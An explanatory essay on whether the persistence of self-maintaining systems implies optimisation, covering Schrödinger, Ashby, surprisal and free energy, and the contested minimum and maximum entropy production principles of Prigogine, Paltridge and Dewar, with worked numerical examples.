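# Thermodynamic accounts of why self-maintaining systems persist, and whether persistence implies optimisation

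## The question and the physics it needs

A self-maintaining system, such as a flame, storm, cell or animal, keeps a recognisable form while the matter and energy in it keep changing. Since the 1940s physicists and theoretical biologists have looked for a general explanation, usually by proposing some quantity that such systems minimise or maximise: the entropy they produce, the work they dissipate or, in Karl Friston's free energy principle, a statistical measure of how improbable their states are. These proposals all rely on an inference from "this system persists" to "this system optimises something". People disagree about whether the inference is valid and, if it is, whether the conclusion adds anything to the premise.

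Things persist for different reasons. A granite boulder lasts because strong bonds hold its minerals together and little in its surroundings can break them. It needs no supply of matter or energy. A candle flame is a region of burning gas that molecules pass through in a fraction of a second, so it lasts only as long as wax and oxygen reach it. A bacterium also depends on supply, but it repairs itself too. When heat damages its proteins, it breaks them down and makes new ones. It also rebuilds the machinery that makes these repairs, which theorists call self-production. A theory of persistence that covers all three cases can't require supply or repair, and one that covers only the bacterium needs some criterion besides persistence.

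### Schrödinger and the export of entropy

In *What Is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how physics and chemistry could account for what happens inside a living body. The puzzle was that an organism stays ordered for years, although ordered things left alone tend to become disordered. This tendency follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which states that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of a thing's molecules would look the same from outside. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Schrödinger's answer centred on negative entropy and a hereditary "code-script". The thermodynamic tradition took up the idea of negative entropy. An organism is not isolated, and it keeps its own entropy down by passing entropy to its surroundings.

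For example, a metal rod might carry 12 watts of heat from a reservoir at 400 kelvin to another at 300 kelvin. Each second the hot reservoir loses 12/400 = 0.03 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 12/300 = 0.04, so the total rises by 0.01. This rate of increase, for system and surroundings together, is the entropy production. The rod itself stays the same, with a constant temperature at each point, but only because heat keeps flowing through it. This is called a non-equilibrium steady state. If both reservoirs are at 300 kelvin, the rod settles into equilibrium, where its temperature is also constant but no heat flows and the entropy production is zero.

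For any system, the rate of change of its entropy S is

dS/dt = σ + J,

where σ is the entropy that processes inside it produce, which the second law forbids to be negative, and J is the net entropy that flows in from outside. If S is to stay constant, J must equal −σ. Whatever a persisting system produces, it has to export. Schrödinger's point follows in one line, and nobody disputes it.

Schrödinger's test excludes very little. A candle that burns six grams of wax an hour gives off about 75 watts, and in a room at 300 kelvin it exports about 0.25 joules per kelvin of entropy every second. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts and exports a little more entropy. The flame passes the test as well as the person does. An unlit candle also passes, since it produces and exports almost no entropy and can sit in a drawer for decades. The second law favours burning in the sense that wax and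 oxygen have less entropy than the gases and heat they could turn into, but the candle won't burn until someone lights it. The law determines the direction of a change, but not whether or how fast it will happen, or which of the many systems able to export entropy will form. According to Rubin and colleagues, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought the crucial issue in Schrödinger's book was the code-script, not the negative entropy.

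### Ashby and the claim that stable systems look adapted

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics (the study of regulation and communication in machines and animals), offered a reason why ordered systems should arise. It does not mention entropy. His *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) disputed the widespread view that no machine could be both strictly determinate and able to reorganise itself. Another paper from that year, *Dynamics of the Cerebral Cortex*, treated the brain as a purely physical system and assumed it was likely that the cortex can reorganise itself in many ways. It argued mathematically from this assumption that the changes must lead to more and more states of equilibrium.

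The argument runs as follows. The state of the cortex is a point that moves along a path, and the set of all possible paths is its "field". Some variables stay fixed until the moving point reaches a critical region, and then they jump, which replaces the whole field with a different one. Suppose that in a fraction p of fields the point follows a path that never meets a critical region. A system that lands in such a field keeps it, while any other system gets a fresh draw. If the draws are independent, the chance that the system has settled after m of them is

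P = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

With p at 0.01, P is 63 per cent after 100 draws and above 99 per cent after 500. Ashby needed only that p is not zero and that the draws continue. In his notes to the paper, he acknowledges that P stays at p for ever in a single field that never changes, so P rises only if fields are repeatedly replaced. He adds that a single change in how the environment is organised can destroy an equilibrium that has already formed, and that the argument no longer applies if the environment keeps changing irregularly.

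Fifteen years later, Ashby extended the claim beyond the cortex. His 1962 paper *Principles of the self-organizing system*, reprinted in a 1968 anthology, states that every isolated, determinate system with unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces the passage. Ashby argued that systems in general go to equilibrium and that most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system on its way to equilibrium passes from a larger number of states to a smaller one. It rejects the states it leaves and retains those it stays in, which Ashby considered selection in a purely objective sense.

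A toy machine with ten states, numbered 0 to 9, illustrates this. At each step it halves its number and drops any remainder. Wherever it starts, only five states are possible after one step, three after two steps, and two after three steps. From the fourth step on, the machine is at 0. If it is moved to 7, it returns to 0. In Ashby's terms, the machine has selected 0, and 0 is "adapted" to the rule.

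If the rule is instead "add one, and go from 9 back to 0", the law is just as fixed and determinate, but the machine cycles through all ten states for ever and selects nothing. Selection happened under the halving rule because different states led to the same successor, which never happens under the counting rule. Ashby's general claim, as he stated it, therefore fails. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, an admirer of Ashby, objects in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that chaotic Hamiltonian systems (systems that conserve energy, such as a set of frictionless colliding balls) can wander over essentially all the states open to them without reaching any equilibrium. At the molecular level, physics describes an isolated system by such energy-conserving laws, under which no two states ever merge. A boulder settles in a hollow because friction passes its energy to the ground as heat.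 Ashby's selection therefore needs the export of entropy that Schrödinger described, or at least a description coarse enough to leave the molecules out. Shalizi still thinks Ashby's idea has merit, and proposes restating the results with "attractor", the modern term for a set of states that draws in its neighbours, in place of "equilibrium".

Even with that repair, the argument may establish little. Ashby held that any determinate system would evolve its "own sort of life and intelligence, possibly in the zero degree", and the "zero degree" troubles readers. If "adapted" means only "returns after a push", then the boulder is adapted to its hollow, and the claim that every such system ends up adapted amounts to little more than the claim that systems which settle end up settled. In a Bactra Review piece on *The Self-Made Tapestry*, a book about natural pattern formation, Shalizi calls Ashby's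 definition of adaptation "more than a little Pickwickian", meaning that Ashby uses the word in a private sense. Ashby's argument was the first general form of the claim that persistence implies optimisation, and later forms have also been criticised as trivial.

### Random motion, stationary density and surprisal

Ashby's machines run without noise. Most later work starts from an equation that adds it:

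dx = f(x) dt + √(2Γ) dW.

Here x is the state of the system, f(x) is the drift, or the velocity x would have without noise, and dW is a random kick. The number Γ sets the strength of the noise. Over a short time Δt, the kicks add a displacement with mean zero and variance 2ΓΔt.

Take a bath of water, and let x be the departure of its temperature from 37 °C. Let the drift be −2x per hour, so that a bath one degree too warm cools at two degrees an hour, and let Γ be 2 (in degrees squared per hour). The temperature of one bath never stops jiggling. But start a thousand such baths at 50 °C, and after some hours the histogram of their temperatures stops changing. That final histogram is the stationary density, p*(x), and when a noisy system reaches it the system is at steady state. To calculate it, balance two flows of probability. The drift carries probability at the rate f p*, and the noise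 spreads it from crowded regions to empty ones at the rate −Γ dp*/dx. For a bath these must cancel everywhere, so

f(x) p*(x) = Γ dp*/dx.

The solution is a bell curve centred on 37 °C with a standard deviation of one degree.

The surprisal of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln p*(x). At 37 °C the bath's surprisal is 0.92 and at 40 °C it is 5.42. (Each value depends on the unit of temperature, but the difference of 4.5 does not. It means that the density at 40 °C is about ninety times lower.) Divide the balance equation by p* and it becomes

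f(x) = −Γ d/dx [−ln p*(x)].

The bath's drift runs down the slope of its own surprisal, so it is true that the bath "minimises surprisal". That result is hard to avoid, because p* was derived from f. A different drift that also held the bath together would give a different p*, and the bath would descend the surprisal defined by that p* instead.

The equation also doesn't specify a mechanism. Suppose one bath has no heater and leaks heat until it matches its room, which is at 37 °C. A second bath has a thermostat and stands in a room at 20 °C. With suitable settings, both obey the same equation, with the same stationary density and the same surprisal at every temperature. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene. If they cool each room by ten degrees, the unheated bath drifts to 27 °C, while the other stays near 37 °C as long as its heater can keep up.

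The stationary density also does not show whether a system is at equilibrium. A molecule that hops among three shapes arranged in a ring, once a second on average in each direction, spends a third of its time in each shape and crosses every link as often clockwise as anticlockwise. If some fuel doubles the clockwise rate, the molecule still spends a third of its time in each shape, so p* is unchanged, but it now makes one net clockwise hop per second on average. Under the usual assumption that the ratio of the two rates reflects the heat each hop releases, the entropy production rises from zero to ln 2, or 0.69, in units of Boltzmann's constant per second. The continuous counterpart of this circulation is called solenoidal flow. It also leaves the stationary density unchanged, and it can appear in the drift when x has two or more dimensions.

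### Two quantities with the name "free energy"

Thermodynamic free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. When a mole of gas doubles its volume at 300 kelvin, it loses about 1,730 joules of free energy, which is the most work it can do on a piston.

Variational free energy comes from statistics. Suppose an observer sees some datum o and has a probabilistic model of the hidden causes s that might have produced it. The exact probabilities of the causes given the datum, p(s|o), are often too hard to compute, so the observer uses an approximation q(s). Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, shows that the variational free energy can take the form

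F = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)].

The first term is the surprisal of the datum. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the exact answer. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so F is an upper bound on the surprisal.

For example, suppose one patient in ten has an infection, and a high thermometer reading occurs in 90 per cent of infected patients and 10 per cent of the rest. The overall probability of a high reading is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so its surprisal is 1.71, and the exact probability that a patient with a high reading is infected is one half. If a doctor estimates this probability at 90 per cent, the divergence is 0.37 and the variational free energy is 2.08. If she revises her estimate to one half, the free energy falls to its minimum of 1.71. This revision does not change the patient's condition, and none of these quantities is measured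 in joules.

Machine learning researchers called their quantity free energy because it had the same mathematical form as Helmholtz's free energy in physics. Kenny complains that Friston's early papers often conflate the two and that this has confused many readers. The two do correspond when p is the distribution that a physical system has at thermal equilibrium and q is its current distribution. KL[q ‖ p], multiplied by temperature and Boltzmann's constant, is then the thermodynamic free energy that the system will lose as heat on its way to equilibrium. Kenny develops the parallel for a brain under sensory stimulation, and labels the discussion speculative.

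The second law's effect on the divergence depends on which distribution p is. When p is the equilibrium distribution, the second law pushes the divergence down, but an organism that reaches equilibrium is dead. A bacterium stays alive by holding its thermodynamic free energy above the minimum. When p is instead the organism's own stationary density, low surprisal means staying in the states usual for a living bacterium, and the second law alone does not push the bacterium toward those states. An argument that switches from one p to the other would seem to derive survival from the second law, even though that law makes things decay.

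### What "optimises" can mean

The word "optimises" is used for at least three claims in this literature. The labels used below to distinguish them are this report's own.

Optimising by description is the weakest, requiring only that someone can write down a function that the system's motion tends to lower or raise. The boulder qualifies because it rolled downhill and now sits at the lowest gravitational energy within reach. So does the unheated bath. Such a claim can still have content, provided the function is defined independently of where the system ends up. Gravitational energy is defined this way, so a boulder that came to rest halfway up a smooth slope would count against the claim. If someone instead derives the function from the system's resting place, no resting place could count against the claim.

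A bred plant optimises by selection. Modern wheat yields more grain than its wild ancestors because farmers sowed seed from the better plants over many generations, although no part of a wheat plant measures the harvest. Saying that something optimises in this sense is a claim about its history, and it needs evidence that alternatives existed and were eliminated because they scored worse. Selection can also happen without a farmer. *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby's 1956 textbook, argues that two billion years of attrition have removed every form defective in its ability to survive. It also says that eyes, roots and claws are formed to maximise the chance of survival, which is too strong a claim. Attrition removes forms that are worse than the available alternatives, but those that remain may still be far from the best possible.

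The thermostat optimises by regulation, meaning that it has a mechanism that responds to departures from a target and corrects them. One can test for the mechanism by disconnecting it. Biologists had this idea long before anyone applied thermodynamics to the question. Rubin and colleagues trace it to the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that all vital processes serve to keep the body's internal environment constant. Ashby made the idea exact in his textbook. He defined survival as staying within a set of acceptable states, so that a mouse survives a cat if the encounter leaves it in one of the states that count as "living mouse". He defined a regulator as whatever stands between disturbances and the variables that have to stay in bounds. He also proved a limit on regulation. If a regulator has three possible responses to nine disturbances, and no response gives the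 same outcome for two different disturbances, then there will be at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. Ashby's regulators include a tortoise's shell, which blocks disturbances without responding to them. Under the narrower definition used here the shell does not regulate, though selection surely accounts for it.

One object can fit several of these descriptions. A bacterium has a stationary density of sorts, a long history of competitors that died out, and chemical circuits that correct its internal state. Even stones can have a history of selection. The pebbles on an old beach are mostly hard because the surf has ground the soft ones to sand. The descriptions therefore classify claims rather than objects, and the recurrent mistake is to prove a claim in one sense and interpret it in another.

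Ashby's summary of his book *Design for a Brain*, quoted on Shalizi's page, shows how easily this happens. It begins with isolated systems that go to equilibrium and equilibria that are "exceptionally resistant" to change, moves to forms that are especially resistant because they produce copies of themselves, and ends with organisms born with a mechanism that lets them learn. Fixed laws account only for the first stage, and only with the help of friction, although each stage sounds like a continuation of the last. The ten-state machine, for example, obeys fixed laws and always returns to 0, but it will never copy or learn anything. Copying also depends on the fact, stated in the 1956 textbook, that many combinations of carbon, nitrogen and a few other elements happen to reproduce themselves, and learning needs a regulator as well.

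## Minimum and maximum entropy production, 1945 to 2013

Every system that depends on a flow of energy or matter through it produces entropy, so entropy production was an obvious candidate for what such systems minimise or maximise. Physicists can calculate it from flows and temperatures without knowing where the system settles, which they could not do for the water bath's surprisal. A claim that the steady state produces the least or most entropy can therefore turn out to be wrong.

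*On Principles of Emergent Organization* (Rupe and Crutchfield, 2023) traces such claims to 1848, when Gustav Kirchhoff found that the currents in an electrical network distribute themselves so that they give off the least heat for the applied voltages. Ilya Prigogine, a chemist in Brussels, proposed the best-known general version in 1945.

### Prigogine's theorem

A thermodynamic force F is a difference that drives a flow J. A difference in 1/T drives heat, for example, and a difference in composition drives matter. The entropy production is the sum of each force times its flow. With two of each,

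σ = F₁J₁ + F₂J₂.

When the forces are small, each flow is proportional to them. One force can also drive the other's flow, since a temperature difference across a mixture of gases moves matter as well as heat. So

J₁ = L₁₁F₁ + L₁₂F₂ and J₂ = L₂₁F₁ + L₂₂F₂.

Lars Onsager had argued in 1931 that L₁₂ equals L₂₁ in cases like this, because the motions of molecules obey the same laws when run backwards.

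Suppose a tube joins a hot flask of mixed gases to a cold one. Reservoirs hold the thermal force F₁ fixed, while F₂, which comes from the difference in composition, is free to change. Putting the flows into σ gives

σ = L₁₁F₁² + 2L₁₂F₁F₂ + L₂₂F₂².

The slope of σ with respect to F₂ is 2(L₁₂F₁ + L₂₂F₂), which is 2J₂. The slope is therefore zero exactly when matter stops moving between the flasks, which is the steady state. Since L₂₂ is positive, σ is at a minimum there. With L₁₁ = 2, the other coefficients equal to 1 and F₁ = 2, the steady state has F₂ = −2 and σ = 4. At F₂ = −1 or −3, σ is 5. The theorem also shows that the steady state is stable, because the flow of matter after a disturbance moves F₂ back towards −2, and σ falls throughout the return.

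The proof relied on L₁₂ and L₂₁ being equal. If they were 1.5 and 0.5 instead, σ would be the same function of F₂, with its minimum at −2, but matter would stop flowing at F₂ = −1.

The theorem also assumes constant coefficients, which even a metal rod lacks. If a rod between reservoirs at 400 and 300 kelvin conducts equally well along its length, its temperature falls evenly and its midpoint is at 350 kelvin. Rupe and Crutchfield calculate the temperature profile that minimises the rod's entropy production and get an exponential curve with the midpoint at 346.4 kelvin, which nobody has observed. The two profiles differ because the coefficient linking the heat flow to the gradient of 1/T is proportional to T², so it changes along the rod. With reservoirs at 301 and 300 kelvin, the midpoints differ by less than a thousandth of a degree. "Near equilibrium" in the theorem means that errors of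 this kind are small enough to ignore.

Kapustin (2024), in *A soluble model of a Non-Equilibrium Steady State*, shows where minimum entropy production fails in a model that can be solved exactly. An electric field drives a charged particle through a weak random landscape, and the particle exchanges energy with its surroundings through friction and noise. Minimising entropy production gives the right distribution of velocities to first order in the field. At second order, the field heats the particle by an amount that depends on how readily the particle passes energy to its surroundings. The entropy production inside the system has no term for that exchange, so minimising this entropy production cannot determine the velocity distribution at second order.

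### Two resistors at different temperatures

An electrical circuit shows the failure with less mathematics. Two 1-ohm resistors are connected in series across 2 volts, and v is the voltage at the point between them. Charge does not build up there, so the current arriving, 2 − v amperes, equals the current leaving, v amperes, which makes v 1 volt.

Minimising the heat gives the same answer. The resistors give off (2 − v)² + v² watts, which is lowest at v = 1. If both are at 300 kelvin, the entropy production is this heat divided by 300, so it is also lowest at 1 volt.

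Now put the second resistor in an oven at 600 kelvin, and choose one whose resistance stays at 1 ohm when hot. The currents do not change. But the entropy production is now

(2 − v)²/300 + v²/600,

which has its minimum at v = 1.33. It is 0.0044 watts per kelvin there and 0.0050 at the true voltage. At 1.33 volts, 0.67 amperes would arrive at the midpoint and 1.33 would leave it, so this is not a steady state at all.

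The physicist Edwin Jaynes made this argument about networks in a 1980 review of Prigogine's principle. The circuit is a difficulty for the principle because each resistor obeys Ohm's law exactly and there are no cross-effects. The state of minimum entropy production depends on the two temperatures, but the actual steady state does not, so they can agree only when the temperatures are equal or nearly equal. With the oven at 303 kelvin, the voltage predicted by the principle is off by five thousandths of a volt.

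### Convection cells and dissipative structures

A shallow layer of oil, heated gently from below, conducts the heat upwards and stays still. Once the temperature difference passes a critical value, the oil starts to circulate in regular, often hexagonal, cells. Prigogine called such patterns dissipative structures, because they exist only while energy flows through them and dissipates. They became the standard physical analogy for living things.

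They also lie outside his theorem. Once the oil moves, it carries heat with it, so the heat flow is no longer proportional to the temperature difference. Moving oil also transports more heat than still oil would at the same temperature difference, so the oil produces more entropy once it starts to move.

Prigogine and Paul Glansdorff proposed another test for systems far from equilibrium. A small disturbance lowers the entropy by a second-order amount. If that deficit shrinks with time, the disturbance is dying out and the state is stable. Prigogine's school called the rate at which it shrinks the excess entropy production. It is calculated by multiplying the disturbance in each force by the disturbance in its flow and adding the products. Joel Keizer and Ronald Fox then published examples in which the test gave the wrong answer about stability when they checked it against the equations of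 motion. According to Rupe and Crutchfield, nobody has rebutted the last of these examples, which was Fox's. In a later textbook, Prigogine and Dilip Kondepudi weakened the criterion and conceded that no general principle determines the state of a system far from equilibrium.

Fluid mechanics explains convection cells by identifying the force that moves the liquid, without using entropy production. Lord Rayleigh calculated when a motionless liquid should become unstable, assuming that warm liquid rises because it is lighter. His threshold disagreed with Henri Bénard's 1900 measurements in layers with an open surface. J. R. A. Pearson later did the same kind of calculation with surface tension in place of buoyancy, and his result matched the experiments.

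In 1975 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that when a system has two stable states, entropy production cannot show which is likelier, because the answer depends on what happens on the way from one state to the other. For example, a jiggling particle might move in a landscape with two equally deep valleys, separated by a ridge six units high, where a unit is the typical thermal energy of the surroundings. The particle spends half its time in each valley. If the temperature is then doubled along part of the left-hand slope, well above the valley floor, where the ground rises by two units, those two units obstruct the particle only as much as one did before. The ridge is now effectively five units high from the left but still six from the right, so the particle is e, or about 2.7, times as likely to be on the right. The particle is hardly ever on the heated slope, and conditions on the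 two valley floors are still identical, including the entropy it produces there, so comparing the floors would not show which valley is likelier.

### Paltridge's climate

In the same year Garth Paltridge, an Australian atmospheric physicist, applied the opposite principle to the Earth. Sunlight heats the tropics more than the poles, and winds and ocean currents carry some of the heat polewards. Paltridge treated the rate of this transport as an unknown, and assumed that it takes whatever value makes the transport produce the most entropy. (He first described the idea as a minimum of "entropy exchange", and changed the wording within a few years.)

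Two boxes are enough to show how this works. Let the tropical box be at 310 kelvin and the polar box at 250 when no heat passes between them. For every 2 watts per square metre that move, the tropical box cools by 1 kelvin and the polar box warms by 1. If the flow is h, the entropy production is

σ = h × (1/T_cold − 1/T_warm).

| Heat moved (W/m²) | Warm box (K) | Cold box (K) | Entropy production (mW/m² per K) |
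|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 310 | 250 | 0 |
| 10 | 305 | 255 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 300 | 260 | 10.3 |
| 30 | 295 | 265 | 11.5 |
| 40 | 290 | 270 | 10.2 |
| 50 | 285 | 275 | 6.4 |
| 60 | 280 | 280 | 0 |

If no heat flows between the boxes, no entropy is produced. A flow of 60 watts also produces none, because the boxes are then at the same temperature. Entropy production peaks just below 30 watts, where the flow has about halved the original temperature difference of 60 kelvin.

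The agreement with the real climate impressed people because Paltridge's calculation did not simulate the storms, trade winds and ocean currents that carry heat to the poles, and had no transport coefficient to adjust. Dewar reports in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem, maximum entropy production* (2003) that Paltridge and later workers found the yearly average flows in the atmosphere and oceans to be close to those that maximise entropy production. He also lists apparent successes with vertical heat flow in the atmosphere, the climates of Mars and of Saturn's moon Titan, the shapes of growing crystals and the metabolism of bacteria.

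However, the rule can't be general as stated. The Moon also has a sunlit equator and cold poles, but it has no air or water to move heat between them. For the rule to apply, a planet needs at least an atmosphere that can carry anything from almost no heat to too much, and something that makes the heat flow settle between those extremes.

It also matters which entropy production is counted. Sunlight reaches the Earth with a temperature of about 5,800 kelvin, and the planet radiates the energy away at about 255 kelvin. If a square metre absorbs 240 watts, that conversion alone produces about 0.9 watts per kelvin, nearly eighty times the peak in the table. Critics asked why the climate should maximise the small part but not the large one. Dewar replied that his theory singles out the entropy that matter produces and treats the radiation as imposed from outside.

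*A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (Bruers, 2007) shows how much depends on this choice. In a simple electrical version of its result, a known 1-ohm resistor and an unknown one are connected in series across 2 volts, with both at the same temperature. The unknown resistor produces the most entropy if it also has a resistance of 1 ohm, in which case it takes half the voltage, much as Paltridge's transport halves the temperature difference. The whole circuit produces the most entropy if the unknown resistor has zero resistance. A radio engineer might match the two resistors on purpose, but an arbitrary resistor does not adjust its resistance to reach either maximum. Anyone who applies Paltridge's rule to the atmosphere has to explain why atmospheric transport would adjust to maximise entropy production when a resistor does not.

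### Dewar's attempted proof

Roderick Dewar tried to supply that explanation. He built on the work of Jaynes, who had recast statistical physics as a method of inference. In that method, a scientist who knows only a few averages assigns probabilities by maximising the information entropy, −Σ p ln p, subject to those averages. This keeps assumptions beyond the known averages to a minimum. According to Dewar, Jaynes had guessed in 1980 that this approach might suit a principle of maximum entropy production better than Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production.

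Dewar applied the method to paths. A path here is the complete history of every molecule in the system over a time τ. He fixed the average densities of energy and matter at the start and the average flows across the boundary, and then maximised the information entropy over all paths. After some algebra with the conservation laws, and leaving aside a term for the two ends of the path, the probability of a path came out proportional to

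exp(τσ/2k),

where σ is the path's rate of entropy production and k is Boltzmann's constant. A path and its exact reverse have opposite values of σ, so the ratio of their probabilities is exp(τσ/k). A path that produces entropy of 5k, for example, is about 150 times as likely as its reverse. Physicists had already found this ratio, the fluctuation theorem, by other means, and the physicist Jeremy England later built his argument about dissipation on a relation of the same family. Its appearance made Dewar's approach look promising.

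Finally, he released the averages he had fixed artificially and asked which of their values could arise along the greatest number of paths. He assumed that the number of paths increases with their entropy production. If it does, the steady state that most paths lead to also has the highest entropy production.

In a model simple enough to solve, Bruers found that the number of paths instead decreases as entropy production rises. Suppose one particle crosses a link at every tick, forwards or backwards, for 100 ticks. About 10²⁹ sequences have 50 forward steps and 50 backward ones, which gives no net flow. About 1.4 × 10²⁸ have 60 forward steps, and only 2.4 × 10²³ have 75. A larger flow produces more entropy but can happen in fewer ways. Near equilibrium, Dewar's reasoning then leads to Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production.

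In 2005 Dewar published a different derivation. It approximated the fluctuations of each flow by a bell curve around the average and combined that curve with the fluctuation theorem, which compares a flow with its reverse. The physicists G. Grinstein and R. Linsker objected in 2007 that he had used approximations outside the range where they hold, both here and in the part of the 2003 paper that deals with sandpiles and similar systems. A bell curve is accurate only close to the average, so it can describe the reversed flow as well only if the average flow is small. The derivation therefore works close to equilibrium, where it was least needed. Bruers made the same point about the 2005 derivation. In his model, when the flow is a tenth of its largest possible value, the true driving force is 0.100 in his units and Dewar's formula gives 0.101. At eight tenths, the true force is 1.10 and the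 formula gives 2.22.

Paquette (2010), in *Comment on an information theoretic approach*, disputed Dewar's path probabilities, on which the rest of the argument depends. Dewar constrained only the initial state and the average flows, so two paths that agree in those must have the same probability. Paquette tested this on a well-understood system, a particle in a warm fluid. In some histories the particle starts at rest, speeds up, slows down and ends at rest. Its kinetic energy is the same at the end as at the start, so the average energy flow is zero however fast it went in between. Dewar's method therefore makes all these histories equally likely, but the faster ones require a rarer sequence of kicks from the fluid. The logarithm of the probability falls with the square of the peak momentum. If one history has a factor of e⁻¹, another with twice the peak momentum has e⁻⁴ and is about twenty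 times less likely. The discrepancy remains when a constant force drives the particle.

### Maximum entropy production as a rule of inference

Dewar changed his position. The title of a paper he published in 2009 calls maximum entropy production an "inference algorithm" that turns physical assumptions into predictions, and ends with "don't shoot the messenger". On this reading, the principle concerns what a scientist should expect given certain assumptions, and a wrong prediction counts against the assumptions. His 2003 paper had already said that a failure is informative because it reveals a constraint the scientist left out. Niven (2009), in *Jaynes' MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, similarly argues that the principle concerns reproducible behaviour and so must be derivable from Jaynes's method.

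This is a legitimate use of probability, and a later version of Friston's principle also maximises entropy subject to constraints. But this approach gives up the claim that made the subject exciting, that the atmosphere itself maximises entropy production. If the maximising is a step in the scientist's calculation, a storm's persistence gives no reason to think that the storm optimises anything.

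Jaynes's method, as a rule of inference, also needs the right constraints, but it does not supply them. In Kapustin's conduction model, the natural constraints are the particle's average energy and average current. Maximising the entropy under these constraints gives the ordinary thermal distribution of velocities, shifted by the current. This distribution is wrong even at first order in the field, because the true one depends on how the random landscape scatters fast and slow particles. A defender can correctly say that the scattering was the missing constraint, but one learns this by solving the model.

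Defenders of the principle disagreed about this retreat. Martyushev and Seleznev (2013), in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, reject the view that the principle is only a statistical procedure that no experiment could refute. As a test, they propose measuring entropy production when a complex system switches from one state to another. If the most probable state is the one with the lowest entropy production, they would accept that their general version of the principle is false.

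### Several principles with one name

The qualification "their version" is necessary because people had been defending and attacking different claims. In *Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime*, Polettini (2013) counts five claims that go by the name "maximum entropy production", and Bruers classifies them similarly.

Martyushev and Seleznev start from a version of the maximum entropy production principle due to Hans Ziegler, who worked on the mechanics of materials. It concerns the law that connects forces to flows and does not predict which steady state a system will reach. Suppose a 1-ohm resistor has 2 volts across it and we don't know Ohm's law. We know only that a current of J amperes dissipates J² watts, and that this must equal the power supplied, 2J. Then J is either 0 or 2. Ziegler's rule selects the value with the greater dissipation,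 2 amperes, which is correct.

Polettini shows that when several flows influence each other and the responses are linear, Ziegler's maximum amounts to Onsager's symmetry. If the cross-effects were unequal, the same forces would produce less entropy. He also explains that this maximum does not contradict Prigogine's minimum, because Prigogine took the response coefficients as known and found the steady state, while in Ziegler's case the steady state and the outside forces are given and the coefficients vary. *The maximum entropy production principle and linear irreversible processes* (2010) also treats the conflict as only apparent, and derives the maximum from Onsager's principle of least dissipation.

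Ziegler's rule can fail when responses are nonlinear. Polettini considers two separate pipes, one with smooth flow, where the pressure drop is proportional to the flow, and one with turbulent flow, where it is proportional to the square of the flow. When both pipes dissipate the same power, applying the rule to the pair gives a pressure drop that is 20 per cent too low in the smooth pipe and 20 per cent too high in the turbulent one. The rule makes the pressure drop in each pipe depend on the flow in the other, although the pipes are independent.

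Martyushev and Seleznev answer examples of this type by pointing out that Ziegler meant his principle only for "complex" systems, whose parts influence each other, and excluded "compound" systems, whose entropy production is a plain sum of independent parts. That exclusion covers the pipes. It less clearly covers Polettini's other example, a molecule that hops among three states, in which each force depends on both of the independent currents and the rule still fails. Martyushev and Seleznev also set aside small sets of chemical reactions with known, unchanging rates, and would presumably put the molecule with those. They say that they fully support Landauer on such systems, and that a competent chemist or radio engineer could assemble known parts so that the entropy production behaved in any way desired.

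That concession removes most of the systems for which anyone can calculate the answer independently, and leaves the principle to apply where it is hardest to check. They suggest that Paltridge succeeded because the climate's responses are nearly linear, in which case maximising the total entropy production would give the same result as Ziegler's local rule. They present this as a hypothesis and say that they have no final answer.

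Another claim is that when a system has several steady states, the most stable one produces the most entropy. The start of convection fits this claim. To test it, Bruers (2007), in *Testing entropy production hypotheses in non-linear steady states*, devised a set of chemical reactions modelled on a food web, with a resource, a consumer that uses it, a predator that uses both, and waste. The supply of resource drives the system, and at some supply rates there are two stable states. Close to the point where one of them disappears, small disturbances to that state die away slowly, so it is the less stable of the two, yet it produces more entropy. The model also contradicts Paltridge's rule, because the resource flow that produces the most entropy does not match any of the stable states. Earlier computer simulations of convection had also shown that patterns which form under stronger heating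 can carry less heat than the unstable patterns they replace. Critics had questioned the numerical methods used in those simulations, but Bruers's model can be solved on paper. However, it is a small set of reactions of the kind that Martyushev and Seleznev exclude, and Bruers knew of no real system that behaves like it.

| Claim | What varies | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Prigogine's minimum | The free forces, with the response coefficients known | Holds near equilibrium if the coefficients are constant and symmetric |
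| Ziegler's maximum | The response law, with the forces known | Holds for linear responses; Polettini's examples contradict it beyond them |
| Paltridge's maximum | One unknown rate of transport at steady state | Agrees with some climates; lacks an accepted derivation; fails in Bruers's reactions |
| The most stable state produces the most entropy | Nothing continuous; it compares separate steady states | Fits the start of convection; fails in Bruers's reactions |
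| Dewar's maximum over paths | The averages that the steady state leaves open | The proof does not work |
| Rule of inference | The scientist's probabilities | A wrong prediction counts against the assumptions put in |

The confusion did practical harm because evidence for one row of the table seemed to support the others. Paltridge's climate results gave Dewar a reason to look for a proof, and people then cited the proof to explain those results. By 2007, Bruers had argued that neither of Dewar's main derivations, even if sound, would yield the quantity that Paltridge maximised.

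Rupe and Crutchfield (2023) conclude that no extremum principle for entropy production is generally accepted for determining non-equilibrium steady states. They call dissipative structures "a failed theory of self-organization" and complain that people still cite the theory without knowing about the counterexamples. They view Jaynes's idea of maximising entropy over paths more favourably. With suitable constraints, it reproduces the ordinary laws of diffusion and heat conduction, but nobody has yet derived new laws from it for systems far from equilibrium.

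They also point out that an extremum of entropy production is redundant where it does coincide with the steady state. In the circuit with both resistors at 300 kelvin, setting the slope of (2 − v)² + v² to zero gives 2 − v = v, which just means that the current arriving at the midpoint equals the current leaving it. Anyone who knew that could have written the equation down at the start. With one resistor at 600 kelvin, the same procedure gives (2 − v)/300 = v/600, which does not express conservation of charge or of any other quantity.

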